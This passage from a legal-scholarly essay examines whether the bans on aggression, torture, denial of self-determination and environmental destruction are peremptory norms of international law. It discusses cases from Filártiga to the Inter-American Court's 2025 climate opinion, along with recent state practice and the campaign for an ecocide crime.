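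The American raid on Venezuela came closer to ignoring the rule. On 3 January 2026, US forces struck targets around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The American ambassador told the Security Council that this was law enforcement, which is not an exception to the Charter's ban on force. Days later President Donald Trump told the *New York Times*, "I don't need international law." Brazil, Chile and Mexico condemned the raid. Several European governments questioned Maduro's legitimacy and called for respect for international law without accusing the United States of breaking it.

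European leaders were much firmer about Greenland, a territory of Denmark that Trump had refused to rule out taking by force. Article 2(4) covers threats as well as attacks, and they insisted that Greenland's future was for its people and Denmark to decide. Later that January, Trump said he would not use force. Their firmness is not surprising, since the threat was against an ally, but it also fits Hathaway and Patrick's view that the ban on conquest has held up better than the rest of the law on force. States have been more tolerant of raids on terrorists, strikes on weapons programmes and interventions to stop atrocities.

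Reactions to Russia have weakened too. In February 2025 a General Assembly resolution that blamed Russia for the invasion received only 93 votes in favor, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Washington was then seeking a deal with Moscow and wanted a text that did not assign blame, so the result probably reflects diplomacy more than anyone's view of the law. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) nevertheless worry in *Might Unmakes Right* that the norm they had credited with ending conquest may be eroding, largely because of Trump's threats.

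### When a breach confirms a rule

In 1970 Thomas Franck argued that Article 2(4) was dead, and blamed the superpowers for stretching self-defence to cover interventions in their own spheres of influence. Louis Henkin replied the next year that reports of its death were exaggerated, because Franck had counted the wars that happened but overlooked those the rule had helped to prevent.

The reasoning in *Nicaragua* supports Henkin. A government that invents an attack to justify an invasion concedes that it needed one, and it gives other states a standard to hold it to. But if every excuse confirms the rule, no number of breaches could count against it. The argument is convincing only if other states reject bad excuses. When they accept an excuse from an ally, or say nothing, the next government can cite it as a precedent. Hathaway and Patrick observe that states that use force advertise their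 permissive readings of the law, while states that do not use force tend to stay quiet.

The treatment of attacks on nuclear sites shows how the ban on aggression might narrow. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. In 2025 the Council condemned neither Israel nor the United States for striking Iranian nuclear sites. This does not prove that the law has changed, since the United States would have vetoed any resolution condemning the strikes, and many states did object. But if enough governments came to accept such strikes as self-defence, the ban would cover less than it did in 1981, even though no one had repealed it.

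Selective condemnation therefore threatens the edges of the ban more than its core. States still reject the annexation of one country by another, and no government has proposed a rule that would allow it. They disagree about what counts as self-defence, and their positions on that often seem to follow their alliances. Non-Western states do this too. South Africa abstained when the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion in March 2022, then criticized the American raid on Venezuela in 2026. Brazil, Chile and Mexico condemned both. They had little to gain by offending Washington, so their protests are better evidence of belief in the ban than those of governments that objected only when a rival used force.

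## Did courts make the torture ban peremptory?

Governments that torture usually deny it, whereas governments that use force usually admit it and argue that it was legal. Because of this denial, governments seldom say whether states could ever agree to permit torture, so lawyers who want to show that the ban is peremptory have relied heavily on court judgments. In six cases between 1980 and 2012, judges went from calling the ban customary law to calling it a peremptory norm. They mostly cited one another, and no case was decided solely on the ban's peremptory rank.

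### Two American cases

In March 1976, Joelito Filártiga, the seventeen-year-old son of a doctor who opposed Paraguay's dictator, died under torture in Asunción. His sister learned that the police inspector she held responsible, Américo Peña-Irala, was living in Brooklyn, and she and her father sued him. A US statute of 1789 let foreigners sue for wrongs that violated "the law of nations". The appeals court had to decide whether the law of nations prohibited an official from torturing a citizen of his own country.

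In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala*, Judge Kaufman (1980) held that torture by state officials violates international law. His evidence was mostly what governments had declared and enacted, including two General Assembly declarations, several human rights treaties, and a survey of constitutions, more than 55 of which banned torture, Paraguay's among them. The most telling evidence was a statement in a US government brief that, in the State Department's experience, no government had claimed a right to torture its own nationals. Governments facing credible accusations usually denied them, or said the act was unauthorized or fell short of torture.

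Kaufman acknowledged that states often broke the rule. Schneebaum, who had represented human rights groups in the case, defended the ruling by arguing that votes, treaties, constitutions and answers to accusations are also state practice. Bruno Simma and Philip Alston later objected that lawyers who proved custom this way were building human rights law out of declarations while disregarding what governments did. Schneebaum's argument is still a good one about custom, but a government that denies torturing anyone has not said whether two governments could agree to suspend the ban, and Kaufman did not claim that the ban was peremptory.

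The Ninth Circuit, another US federal appeals court, did call the ban peremptory in 1992. José Siderman said that Argentina's military government had tortured him and seized his family's business because they were Jewish. He sued Argentina itself, arguing that a state has no immunity when it violates a peremptory norm. To show that the torture ban was such a norm, the judges relied on Kaufman's survey, while admitting that he had not been considering *jus cogens*, and on a 1988 ruling that had mentioned torture in a dispute over American support for the Contras. They also cited the American Law Institute's summary of the law and a few law review articles. They added that no state claims a right to torture, a fact Kaufman had used only to show that the ban was customary.

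Siderman's argument about immunity still failed, because Congress had listed the exceptions to state immunity and breach of a peremptory norm was not one of them. But his torture claim survived because the judges thought Argentina might have waived its immunity by asking a California court to serve him with papers in a criminal case that he called a pretext.

### What the 1984 convention added

Between these two rulings, states wrote a treaty on torture. The General Assembly adopted the Convention against Torture by consensus in December 1984, and it came into force in June 1987. Parties must make torture a crime. They must also extradite any suspect found on their territory or submit the case to their own prosecutors, even if the torture took place abroad. Some governments had wanted to limit this last duty, but they dropped their objections in 1984.

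The convention also provides that no exceptional circumstances, including war, can justify torture. Lawyers often cite this as proof that the ban is peremptory. But a state "derogates" from a human rights treaty when it suspends a right during an emergency, while derogation in Article 53 means an agreement among states to set a rule aside. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights forbids governments, even in an emergency, to imprison people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract, and hardly anyone calls that rule peremptory. The Convention against Torture also lets a party withdraw on a year's notice. The convention is strong evidence that governments wanted an absolute ban, but weaker evidence that they thought no later treaty could change it.

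### From The Hague to London and Strasbourg

In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who had interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. Torture in war was plainly a crime already, so the judges could have convicted him without deciding whether the ban was peremptory. ICTY (1998) nevertheless declared that the ban had become peremptory because of the importance of the values it protects. The supporting footnote cites a comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts; a 1986 report by the UN's special rapporteur on torture; and five American rulings, including Siderman's.

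The International Law Commission counts national judgments as evidence of what states accept, but five judgments from one country show at most one state's position, and committees and rapporteurs are not states. The footnote is therefore weak evidence that governments everywhere regarded the ban as peremptory.

One of the three judges was Antonio Cassese, the scholar who wondered whether the Vienna Convention's articles on peremptory norms had been a flop. He and his colleagues suggested that the torture ban's peremptory status has effects besides voiding treaties: other states should not recognize an amnesty for torturers, any state may prosecute a torturer it finds on its territory, and no time limit should bar the prosecution. The ICTY stated some of these effects tentatively, and it didn't need any of them to decide the case.

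Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, quoted the judgment less than four months later in *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999). General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, was in London for medical treatment when Spain asked Britain to extradite him. The judges considered whether a former head of state had immunity for torture he was accused of organizing. They decided by 6 votes to 1 that he did not, a margin that *The Pinochet Case No. 3* (1999), a journal note, calls "impressive".

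Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that the ban was peremptory but doubted that this alone would have removed Pinochet's immunity. In his view, the 1984 convention removed it by creating a worldwide system for prosecuting officials who torture. He reasoned that states could not have meant to set up such a system and leave every official immune from it. The immunity therefore ended only in late 1988, once the convention bound all three of Chile, Spain and Britain. British law had not covered torture abroad until September of that year. Most of the alleged torture dated from the 1970s, so only a small part of the Spanish case survived.

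In the Pinochet hearing, unlike the earlier cases, a government accepted that the torture ban is peremptory even though this might have hurt its own claim. Chile had joined the proceedings because the immunity at stake belonged to it, and it made the concession before the House of Lords. The concession would be more impressive if it had come from Pinochet's own government rather than from an elected one nine years after he left power.

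In *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights cited the Furundžija and Pinochet judgments and accepted that the ban on torture was peremptory. Sulaiman Al-Adsani, a British and Kuwaiti national, said that Kuwaiti officials had helped to torture him in 1991. English courts had refused to hear his claim against Kuwait because of state immunity, and he argued that this denied him access to a court. The European Court held by 9 votes to 8 that Kuwait kept its immunity. The majority distinguished a civil claim against a state from the criminal trial of an individual, and found no settled practice of lifting immunity in civil claims. The main dissent argued that a state cannot use an ordinary rule such as immunity to escape the consequences of breaking a peremptory one.

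The closeness of that vote suggests that agreeing on the ban's rank committed the judges to little, since they could all call it peremptory while disagreeing about whether this would help anyone who had been tortured. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) sided with the majority in February 2012, in Germany's case against Italy. It reasoned that immunity determines which court may hear a claim, not whether the conduct was lawful, so the two rules do not conflict.

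In July 2012, the International Court of Justice called the torture ban peremptory in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom it accused of large-scale torture. In paragraph 99 of the judgment, the Court cited no earlier rulings on the ban's rank. It pointed to widely accepted treaties and declarations, bans in the law of almost every state, and regular denunciations of torture in national and international bodies. This was close to the evidence Judge Kaufman had listed in *Filártiga* in 1980, and again it was better evidence that the ban was customary law than that it was peremptory. The Court decided the case on Senegal's duty to prosecute under the 1984 torture convention, and Judge Ronny Abraham pointed out that it could have left out the remark about peremptory rank. The Court also held that this duty covered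 only torture committed after the convention bound Senegal in 1987, so the ban's rank did not extend the duty to earlier crimes.

### Did states accept what the judges declared?

Critics can argue from this record that judges made the norm by quoting one another. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the ban was peremptory from evidence Kaufman had gathered about whether it was customary law. The ICTY cited the Ninth Circuit, the House of Lords quoted the ICTY, and the European Court of Human Rights cited both the ICTY and the House of Lords. These judgments share much of the same evidence, so treating them as separate confirmations counts that evidence several times.

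The usual reply, that governments could have objected but did not, is weak because few governments would want to protest against a judgment that condemns torture. But some did more than stay silent. The US government had supported the Filártigas in court, and in March 1992 Congress passed a law that let American citizens as well as foreigners sue torturers who had acted for foreign governments.

The best evidence comes from the General Assembly. By the mid-2000s its regular resolution on torture, which it normally adopts without a vote, recalled that international, regional and national courts had recognized the ban as peremptory. Later versions state the ban's rank directly. These resolutions address the question that Kaufman's evidence left open, and they have support from every region. Because they came after the judgments, courts seem to have stated the claim before most governments did,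 and governments then adopted it. This order is odd if judges are supposed to find acceptance that already exists, but the later acceptance is still real.

The consent account fits the resolutions well, though governments gave up little by voting for them. We can learn more from what a powerful government did when it wanted to use methods that most people would call torture.

### The American memoranda of 2002

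On 1 August 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the White House a memorandum on the statute that implements the Convention against Torture. The convention defines torture as the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering" for purposes such as obtaining information. According to the memorandum, physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of organ failure, impairment of bodily function or death. A second memorandum of the same date approved ten methods for interrogating a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

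The lawyers thus used the approach the State Department had described in 1980, classifying the treatment as something less than torture. Neither memorandum claimed that international law permits torture, which supports the view that even a very powerful state could not openly reject the ban.

The lawyers did more than narrow the definition of torture. The first memorandum also argued that Congress could not stop the president, as commander in chief, from ordering such interrogations. In January 2002 the same office had advised that customary international law does not bind the president under American law. A government can hold these views and still admit that torture breaches international law, but the admission would make little practical difference to its interrogators.

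The first memorandum leaked in June 2004, weeks after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, told the Senate that it was perhaps the most clearly erroneous legal opinion he had ever read. Jack Goldsmith, who doubts in a book with Eric Posner that customary law constrains strong states, headed the office by then and withdrew the memorandum the month it leaked. Its replacement, issued in December, called torture abhorrent and dropped the comparison with organ failure, but a footnote said the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. In January 2009, President Barack Obama ordered officials to stop relying on these opinions. The United States prosecuted none of the officials who had approved the methods.

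Other governments did little to enforce the ban, and many helped to break it, as the strong-state version of the power account predicts. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights group, counted 54 that had taken part in the CIA's secret detentions and transfers. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible for its part in the torture of two prisoners, including Abu Zubaydah, at a secret CIA site. Such arrangements come closer to derogation than anything in the six torture cases, because one government agreed to let another hold and interrogate prisoners on its territory. Yet Poland did not argue that the arrangement made torture lawful, and for years it would not confirm that the site had existed.

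Scholars have disagreed about the damage. Ryder McKeown wrote in 2009 of the "slow death of the torture norm", because American officials had made it respectable to argue about exceptions. Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink found more limited damage in *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), which compared how governments behaved before and after the American policy. They found no effect on worldwide human rights trends, but they found one on states that had helped the CIA, especially those with weak legal protections at home. Their conclusion seems more accurate. The ban remained peremptory, but it did not protect the prisoners, and a government can still mistreat people severely if it avoids the word "torture".

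### Self-determination in 2024

The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, makes a similar declaration about a more contested norm. It states that the right to self-determination is peremptory "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". The court cited Article 1 of the two 1966 human rights covenants, a comment by the Human Rights Committee, several General Assembly resolutions that call the right inalienable, and its own earlier description of it as a fundamental human right. These sources show how important the right is, but not that governments think no agreement can override it.

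The Court had not previously called self-determination peremptory, and Cleveland regrets in *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* that it did not explain its reference to foreign occupation. Any occupation, even a lawful one, temporarily limits self-determination. Cleveland therefore reads the phrase as referring to occupations that resemble colonial rule because they last for decades and involve annexation. This reading is sensible, although the Court did not state it. Cleveland adds that the Court did not need to call the right peremptory. Its conclusions about other states' duties rest on the idea that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states, and it called the right peremptory simply because it thought that was correct.

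Dire Tladi, who had drafted the Commission's test before joining the Court, offered some of the missing evidence in a separate declaration. No state had opposed the norm's peremptory status when the Commission finished its work on state responsibility in 2001. Of the 86 states that commented on the later conclusions, only Israel, the United States, Britain, Estonia and Morocco questioned that status. Arcari (2024), in *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded*, replies that these five come from an important part of the international community, so the majority may not be "representative" as the Commission requires. This objection is not very strong, since most Western governments were not among the five. A bigger problem is that Tladi's count treats a failure to object as acceptance, and more than half of the UN's members did not comment.

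Arcari is more persuasive in objecting to limiting the peremptory norm to foreign occupation, which risks making it a norm "à la carte". A people whose government denies them any share in power because of their race also has a right to self-determination, even though no foreign state occupies their land. If that right is not peremptory, other states might be free to make agreements that delay it or attach conditions to it. Tladi answers that the Court left such cases open. That avoids this result, but governments still do not know how far the norm extends.

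In September 2024 the General Assembly repeated the Court's statement, with the same limit, in a resolution that passed by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions. States responded to the opinion much faster than they had to the torture rulings. But the resolution also demanded that Israel withdraw within twelve months, so it is hard to know how many governments were voting on the peremptory status of self-determination.

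The Court's statement may have had a practical purpose. Some governments had argued that Palestinian self-determination had to be balanced against Israel's security and left to negotiation under the Oslo Accords, the 1990s agreements between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Court held that the accords do not allow Israel to annex territory or stay permanently for the sake of its security. Arcari doubts that the judges meant to imply that the accords were void, and thinks they wanted others to interpret the accords consistently with a peremptory right. If so, this use of the concept is closer to the purpose of Article 53 than its use in any of the six torture cases, none of which concerned an agreement that might have permitted torture.

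## Can the Inter-American Court speak for all states?

The International Court of Justice has named few peremptory norms. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has named more, including several missing from the International Law Commission's annex. Peremptory norms bind every state, so when the Inter-American Court names one, it makes a claim about all of them. Yet only about twenty states, roughly a tenth of the UN's members, let the court decide cases against them.

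The court has seven judges and mainly applies the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty. Its judgments bind the state concerned. It also gives advisory opinions, which any member of the Organization of American States (OAS) may request, even one that does not accept the court's power to decide cases. Squeff and Rosa (2018), in *Jus Cogens: An European Concept?*, describe these opinions as authoritative interpretations that states have no obligation to follow. Several of the court's boldest statements about peremptory norms come from advisory opinions, which do not decide a case against any state.

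### Equality, disappearance and asylum

The court first examined peremptory norms at length in Advisory Opinion 18, ten years after its passing remark about the Saramaka agreement. Mexico had asked for the opinion in 2002, weeks after the US Supreme Court denied back pay to an undocumented worker whose employer had illegally fired him for supporting a union. In 2003 the judges held that equality and non-discrimination had "entered into the domain of jus cogens", because the whole national and international legal order rests on them. States could still control immigration, but could not use immigration policy to justify denying labour rights to people already working.

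This reasoning shows that equality is fundamental, but not that governments think no treaty can limit it. The judges also allowed states to draw reasonable distinctions between migrants and citizens, so the norm's scope depends on which distinctions count as reasonable, and governments dispute that constantly. In 2005, in a case about a prisoner flogged in Trinidad and Tobago, the court extended the peremptory ban on torture to all cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, which raises a similar problem.

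*Goiburú v. Paraguay* (2006) is closer to what Article 53 was written for because governments cooperated to commit the wrong, whereas most torture cases involve only one government. Agustín Goiburú, a doctor who opposed Paraguay's dictatorship, disappeared in 1977 after agents seized him in Argentina. His abduction was part of Operation Condor, in which the security services of several South American dictatorships helped one another hunt down exiles.

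The judges held that the ban on forced disappearance had become peremptory, and so had the duty to investigate and punish those responsible. They relied on the gravity of the crime, the rights it violates and the preamble to a 1994 inter-American convention. They also called access to justice peremptory, so that such crimes would not go unpunished. The duty to punish has larger consequences than the ban. If that duty is peremptory, two states could not validly end a war with a treaty that grants an amnesty for disappearances. Governments negotiating a peace might well want to keep that option, and the preamble to a regional convention is poor evidence that states have given it up.

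In 2018 the court recognized non-refoulement, the rule against sending people to a place where they risk persecution or torture, as another peremptory norm. It did so in Advisory Opinion 25, which Ecuador requested while Julian Assange was living in its London embassy. The judges treated the rule as a safeguard for rights that no emergency can suspend, such as the right to life.

Peremptory status matters in practice in the Americas because governments there sometimes leave the regional human rights system. Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what duties a state keeps after it withdraws from the American Convention and the OAS Charter. The court answered in *Opinión Consultiva OC-26/20* (2020) that peremptory norms, among others, continue to bind such a state.

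### Dignity before consent

The preamble to the American Convention bases human rights on the attributes of the human person. If that is right, governments recognize these rights but do not create them, and a judge deciding whether a norm is peremptory should ask what human dignity requires, not how many governments agree. This view has appeal in Latin America, where the governments whose agreement would count had often been responsible for torture and disappearances.

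Cançado Trindade did more than anyone to bring this view into the court's case law. He was the court's president when it adopted Advisory Opinion 18, and in a separate opinion he described peremptory norms as an open category that grows as the "universal juridical conscience" awakens to new needs for protection. He pressed his colleagues for more than two years to include access to justice among these norms, and they did so in *Goiburú*.

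Dignity is not much help in deciding which rights are peremptory, because it also supports rights to education and food, which hardly anyone considers peremptory. Judges therefore have to rely largely on their own consciences, which is the usual objection to natural-law theories.

### The ban on irreversible environmental damage

In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. Its *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), adopted on 29 May 2025 and released in July, declared a peremptory ban on human conduct "that may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem" on which the life of species depends. Markus Gehring, who quotes these words in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), notes that no international court had done this before.

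The opinion's examples include the irreversible clearing of primary forests crucial to the climate, massive loss of species, and lasting pollution of fresh water, the oceans or the atmosphere. Another is permanent disruption of the natural carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus cycles. Some of this conduct overlaps with proposals for a crime of ecocide.

The scope of the ban is still uncertain. The words "may irreversibly affect" seem to cover conduct that only risks such harm, whereas the court's official summary refers to "causing massive and irreversible damage". The ban is also hard to apply to a single treaty. An agreement to supply oil for thirty years would add only slightly to warming, and neither wording specifies how large a contribution would make a treaty void.

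The judges argued that a categorical ban on destroying the conditions for healthy life is necessary to protect the human rights that peremptory norms already cover. Nobody can enjoy those rights on a planet that cannot support healthy life, they reasoned, so without the ban the law would undermine its own protections. They relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret rights and duties in a way that achieves their purpose. They added that the values behind the ban are universal and that the ban is compatible with existing law.

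This argument does not fully support the judges' conclusion, because something can be necessary for a peremptory norm to work without being peremptory itself. The ban on torture is of little use without honest courts and trained police, yet two states may freely amend a treaty on police training. The climate case is stronger because irreversible damage, unlike a broken police force, cannot be repaired. That gives governments a reason to accept a ban on causing such damage, but it does not show that they have accepted one.

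The judges claimed that states had "reached consensus on existential risks" and identified the conduct that causes them. But states can agree that a danger exists without agreeing that no treaty may permit the conduct behind it. Governments can accept the findings of climate scientists and still want to bargain over who cuts emissions, by how much and when.

### Four votes to three

The finding on the environmental ban passed by four votes to three (Cardoso Campos, 2025, *Symposium on the Inter-American Court Advisory Opinions regarding the climate emergency*). The court's president, Nancy Hernández López, and judges Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto dissented, though all three joined other parts of the opinion.

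In 2023, in a case about pollution from a smelter at La Oroya in Peru, the court had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a norm. Pérez Goldberg found it hard to understand how an obligation that lacked sufficient consensus then could have gained it in little more than a year. The change seems to have come from within the court. Three judges had already argued in 2023 that states recognized the ban as peremptory, and in 2025 Verónica Gómez supplied the fourth vote. A very large and representative majority of states can form quickly, but one would expect some sign of it outside the court.

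The court's president, Nancy Hernández López, praised the opinion as a landmark but rejected its finding on *jus cogens* (Hernández López, 2025, *Voto de la jueza Nancy Hernandez López*). She thought that states might owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent irreversible damage, but that this would not make the duty peremptory. She also dissented from the recognition of Nature as a holder of rights, since the American Convention defines a person as a human being. In her view, judges could not change that definition by interpretation, and states would have to amend the convention or write a new treaty.

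Three weeks after the Inter-American Court released its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change and took much the same position. It unanimously held that each state owes all other states duties to protect the climate system. Cerqueira points out in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* that it did not call those duties peremptory.

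### How much support the climate finding has

Governments gave the International Court of Justice their views before it ruled. According to Gehring, Burkina Faso argued that protecting the climate is a peremptory duty, while Vanuatu, Kiribati, Ghana and Panama suggested that some environmental norms might have that rank. El Salvador asked whether the right to a healthy environment was acquiring that rank. Several other states denied that any climate norm was peremptory. Gehring sees the supporters as the beginnings of broad representation because they come from several continents. But he names fewer than ten, none of them European, out of the nearly one hundred states that took part, which is well short of the Commission's standard.

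The proceedings in San José add little evidence that states accept the norm. They drew written submissions from 613 participants, more than any earlier case before the court, but only nine were states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026). The rest were mostly campaign groups, universities and indigenous or rural communities. Their participation is a good reason for judges to take the harm seriously, but it cannot replace acceptance by states.

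Scholars disagree about whether this matters. Gehring admits that the judges did not follow the Commission's method, and suspects that they relied on effectiveness because they were uneasy about the lack of worldwide recognition. He would interpret the requirement of acceptance "more dynamically" when human life itself is at risk. Cardoso Campos also sides with the majority, arguing that human rights treaties must evolve to remain useful in a crisis. Cerqueira replies that governments can easily evade a duty that rests on weak reasoning, especially when the court cannot force them to comply.

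In a 2026 Verfassungsblog article, Hernández López, who dissented, calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution and describes it as an invitation to debate. The description is generous, but it is awkward for a norm that is supposed to bind everyone already.

### Whose priorities are on the standard list?

Gerald Neuman and Dinah Shelton, two American specialists in human rights law, had criticized the court long before the climate opinion for offering little evidence that states around the world accept its norms as peremptory. Neuman also thought it gave too little weight to the consent of states in its own region. The court's record from Advisory Opinion 18 onwards largely supports their criticism.

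Squeff and Rosa answer that the demand for worldwide acceptance is itself biased. In their view, a few powerful states have long dominated international law, so "the international community as a whole" tends to mean Europe and its allies, and the standard list of peremptory norms reflects what those states care about. They point out that the American Convention protects more rights from suspension in an emergency than the UN's covenant on civil and political rights does. The additional ones include political rights and the rights to a name and a nationality. They also think that judges from the region can apply local values in a way that the International Court of Justice, whose judges come from all over the world, cannot.

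Critics who call the list of peremptory norms European are right to ask who decides what the community accepts, but they overstate how European the list is. Developing and socialist countries were the strongest supporters of peremptory norms at the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, and the International Law Commission's annex includes self-determination and apartheid, both priorities of newly independent states. The Commission's standard also requires support from across regions, so a consensus within Europe or Latin America alone would not be enough. The Inter-American Court's climate vote divided Latin American judges rather than setting Latin America against Europe. All seven judges came from Latin America, and two of the three dissenters were from Chile and Colombia, the countries that had asked for the opinion.

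If different regions have different fundamental values, the court could avoid speaking for all states by declaring a regional peremptory norm, which no state in the Americas may set aside but which does not bind states elsewhere. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights came close to this in 1987, when it found that OAS members recognized a *jus cogens* ban on executing children. In 2002, however, the Commission described a ban on executing anyone under eighteen as a norm for all states.

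Several lawyers have defended the idea. Giorgio Gaja, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that nobody had given a convincing reason to rule it out. Alain Pellet believed that Europe already had its own system of peremptory human rights. But in 2018, Britain, Greece, South Africa, Thailand, the United States and the Nordic countries expressed doubts about the idea or rejected it. Tladi's *Fourth report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2019) explains why he did too.

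He asks why a state should be absolutely bound by values that its neighbours hold but the rest of the world may not, particularly if those neighbours are hostile to it. If the state could opt out by objecting, the norm would not be peremptory. It is also unclear which states belong to a region, for example whether Russia is part of Europe.

The most serious difficulty with regional peremptory norms is how they would affect treaties with states outside the region. Suppose Chile and Japan made a treaty that violated a peremptory norm of the Americas. If the treaty were void, Japan would lose its rights under it because of a norm it had never accepted, but if it were valid, Chile could escape the norm by making agreements outside its region. Tladi also found no state practice to support regional peremptory norms, and noted that the Inter-American Court has never described its own norms as regional.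 He proposed no conclusion on the subject and left it to the commentary.

### Which of the court's norms have spread

A regional rule can still become universal if other states adopt it. Tladi suggests that the ban on forced disappearance, which began in the Americas, may be an example. The General Assembly adopted a worldwide convention against the practice in December 2006. Its drafters had finished the text before *Goiburú*, so they did not take the idea from that judgment. Fewer than half of the UN's members have joined the convention. The annex does not list forced disappearance separately, but it does list crimes against humanity, which include widespread or systematic disappearances.

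Non-refoulement had support elsewhere before the court took it up. In 1982 the governments on the executive committee of the UN refugee agency observed that the rule was gradually becoming peremptory. But the 1951 Refugee Convention lets states return a refugee who endangers their security. A ban on returning anyone to torture has no such exception and has a much better claim to peremptory rank. The annex includes neither version.

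The norm of equality has gained acceptance beyond the Court only in a narrower form. The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid, but not of discrimination in general. The list also covers torture but not other cruel or degrading treatment.

Access to justice has gained the least acceptance as a peremptory norm. After Cançado Trindade moved to the International Court of Justice, he argued in Germany's case against Italy that a state should not have immunity for grave violations of peremptory norms, but the majority disagreed. Even the Inter-American Court has retreated. Cerqueira finds that its recent judgments call the ban on crimes against humanity peremptory but avoid saying the same of the duty to investigate them. He warns that later judges may ignore the climate finding in the same way. That finding passed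 by a single vote, so one new judge could be enough for the Court to abandon it.

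## Are bans on ecocide and nuclear use becoming peremptory?

The International Law Commission's annex of peremptory norms includes neither a ban on massive environmental destruction, which campaigners call ecocide, nor a ban on using nuclear weapons. The moral case for adding them is easy to make, since either act could ruin the lives of people in countries that had no part in the decision. But the Commission's test requires a general rule and then acceptance that no agreement can override it. Few governments have addressed whether an agreement could override a ban on ecocide, and several of the strongest governments deny that there is a general rule against using nuclear weapons.

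### What a ban on ecocide would cover

Most campaigners now use the definition of ecocide that a panel of lawyers proposed in June 2021. Stop Ecocide International's *Legal definition of ecocide drafted by Independent Expert Panel* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe damage to the environment. The damage must also be either widespread, for instance because it crosses a border or affects a whole species, or long-term, meaning that nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. The damage need not occur, so a mine owner who recklessly runs a dam that will probably burst and poison a river system could be guilty even if the dam holds.

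An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. This test is hard to reconcile with peremptory status, because the bans on torture and slavery don't allow benefits as a justification. But humanitarian law, whose basic rules are in the annex, also lets commanders weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, so a balancing test alone cannot disqualify a norm.

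The word "unlawful" makes it harder to treat the ban on ecocide as peremptory, because a peremptory norm is supposed to limit what treaties can permit, and whether an act is unlawful depends partly on what treaties already permit. Under the draft elements of the crime in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), an act is unlawful if it violates applicable national or international law. Suppose two states sign a treaty that lets a mine destroy a wetland on their border, and both change their own laws to match. Unless some other rule forbids the mine, a prosecutor would have to rely on the definition's alternative test and prove that the act is wanton.

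### Support for an ecocide law

On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding the panel's definition of ecocide to the Rome Statute, according to *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly* (Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025). An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the International Criminal Court's members and then ratification. It was too soon to expect such a majority, according to the Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*. Even if the amendment passed, the Statute's rule for new crimes would prevent the Court from trying a member state's nationals for ecocide unless that state had accepted the amendment.

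Progress has been slow, partly because the ICC members' working group spent much of 2025 on the crime of aggression. According to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026), the members' annual meeting runs from 30 November to 7 December 2026. As of 5 December, members do not appear to have voted on ecocide.

National laws have changed faster. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Mauritius created a crime of ecocide in April 2026, with sentences of up to ten years, and that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September. Croatia's government has sent a similar proposal to parliament. The Council of Europe opened a convention on environmental crime for signature in December 2025. It does not use the word "ecocide", but its parties must punish intentional acts that cause irreversible, extensive and substantial damage to an ecosystem.

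Domestic ecocide laws are decent evidence that a general rule against ecocide is forming, but little evidence that the rule is peremptory. A legislature that makes ecocide a domestic crime has not considered whether two governments could permit it by treaty. Russia and Belarus have had ecocide in their criminal codes since the 1990s, though neither is known for wanting international limits on how it treats the environment.

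Governments first voted on recognizing ecocide as a crime in October 2025, at a congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include states and private groups. Jojo Mehta, who runs Stop Ecocide International, told The Brussels Times that 46 states took part, more voted in favour than abstained, and only a handful objected. Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway were among the objectors. Norway usually supports international courts, but it also exports a lot of oil and gas, so its vote suggests that economic interests mattered more in this vote than general attitudes to law. The 46 states that took part make up less than a quarter of the UN's membership.

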